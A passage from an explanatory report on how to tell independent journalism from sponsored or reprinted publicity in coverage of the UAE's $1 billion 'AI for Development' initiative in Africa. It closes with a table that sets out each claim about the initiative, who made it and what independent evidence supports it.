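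### Telling reporting from publicity

Some sponsored articles are labelled. The National's longest account of the forum ends with a note that the newspaper produced it in partnership with ADEX. InfoWire's *The Rise of Emirati Aid Signals a Shift in Africa* (2026), which appeared on allAfrica, is labelled "Content from a Premium Partner". Both websites also publish ordinary journalism, so readers need to check each article, not just the outlet.

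Reprinted announcements are harder to spot because they often have no label, but readers can find them by searching for a distinctive sentence. For example, the statement that the initiative aims to "bolster economic and social development across the continent" appears in Dubai Eye's *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative in Africa*, which credits the state news agency WAM, and in The Guardian Nigeria's *UAE launches $1bn initiative to advance digital infrastructure in Africa*. It also appears on Media Update, a South African site. All three outlets published the same official text, so their reports don't show that journalists in three countries confirmed the story.

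An accurate article can still be selective. When the UN mission released its findings on Sudan, Africanews began its report with the network that supplied the RSF, while The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, began with the army's drones. The Standard's article on the $168 billion of announced projects took its total from the Financial Times but left out that newspaper's criticism of the UAE. *From capital to credibility*, published in Khaleej Times, favoured communication that ensures "the narrative around investment reinforces, rather than undermines, the economic agenda".

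Nobody appears to have published an independent investigation of AI for Development like Bloomberg's account of the payment dispute over the Kenyan data centre, which revealed information that the organisation behind the project would not have volunteered. Reuters and Semafor wrote their own short reports of the launch, but they could only confirm that the UAE had made the promise.

| Claim | Who made it | Independent support |
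|---|---|---|
| The UAE will provide $1 billion | The Crown Prince and Al Hajeri | Reuters and Semafor reported the promise, but no spending |
| Inquiries exceed $1 billion | An ADEX officer at ADEX's own forum | None found |
| More than 10 per cent is being deployed | The same ADEX officer | None found |
| G42 has projects in Togo, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda | Al Mansoori of G42 | Memoranda in Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda, nothing found for Togo |
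| An ADEX loan paid for Angola's national cloud | ADFD | Angola's finance ministry gave a matching price, and reporters covered the opening |
| "AI Powers Africa" reached more than 17 countries | Global Advisors Communications | None found |

If an African finance ministry listed an ADEX loan for an AI project in its public debt report, that would be better evidence of the initiative's progress.
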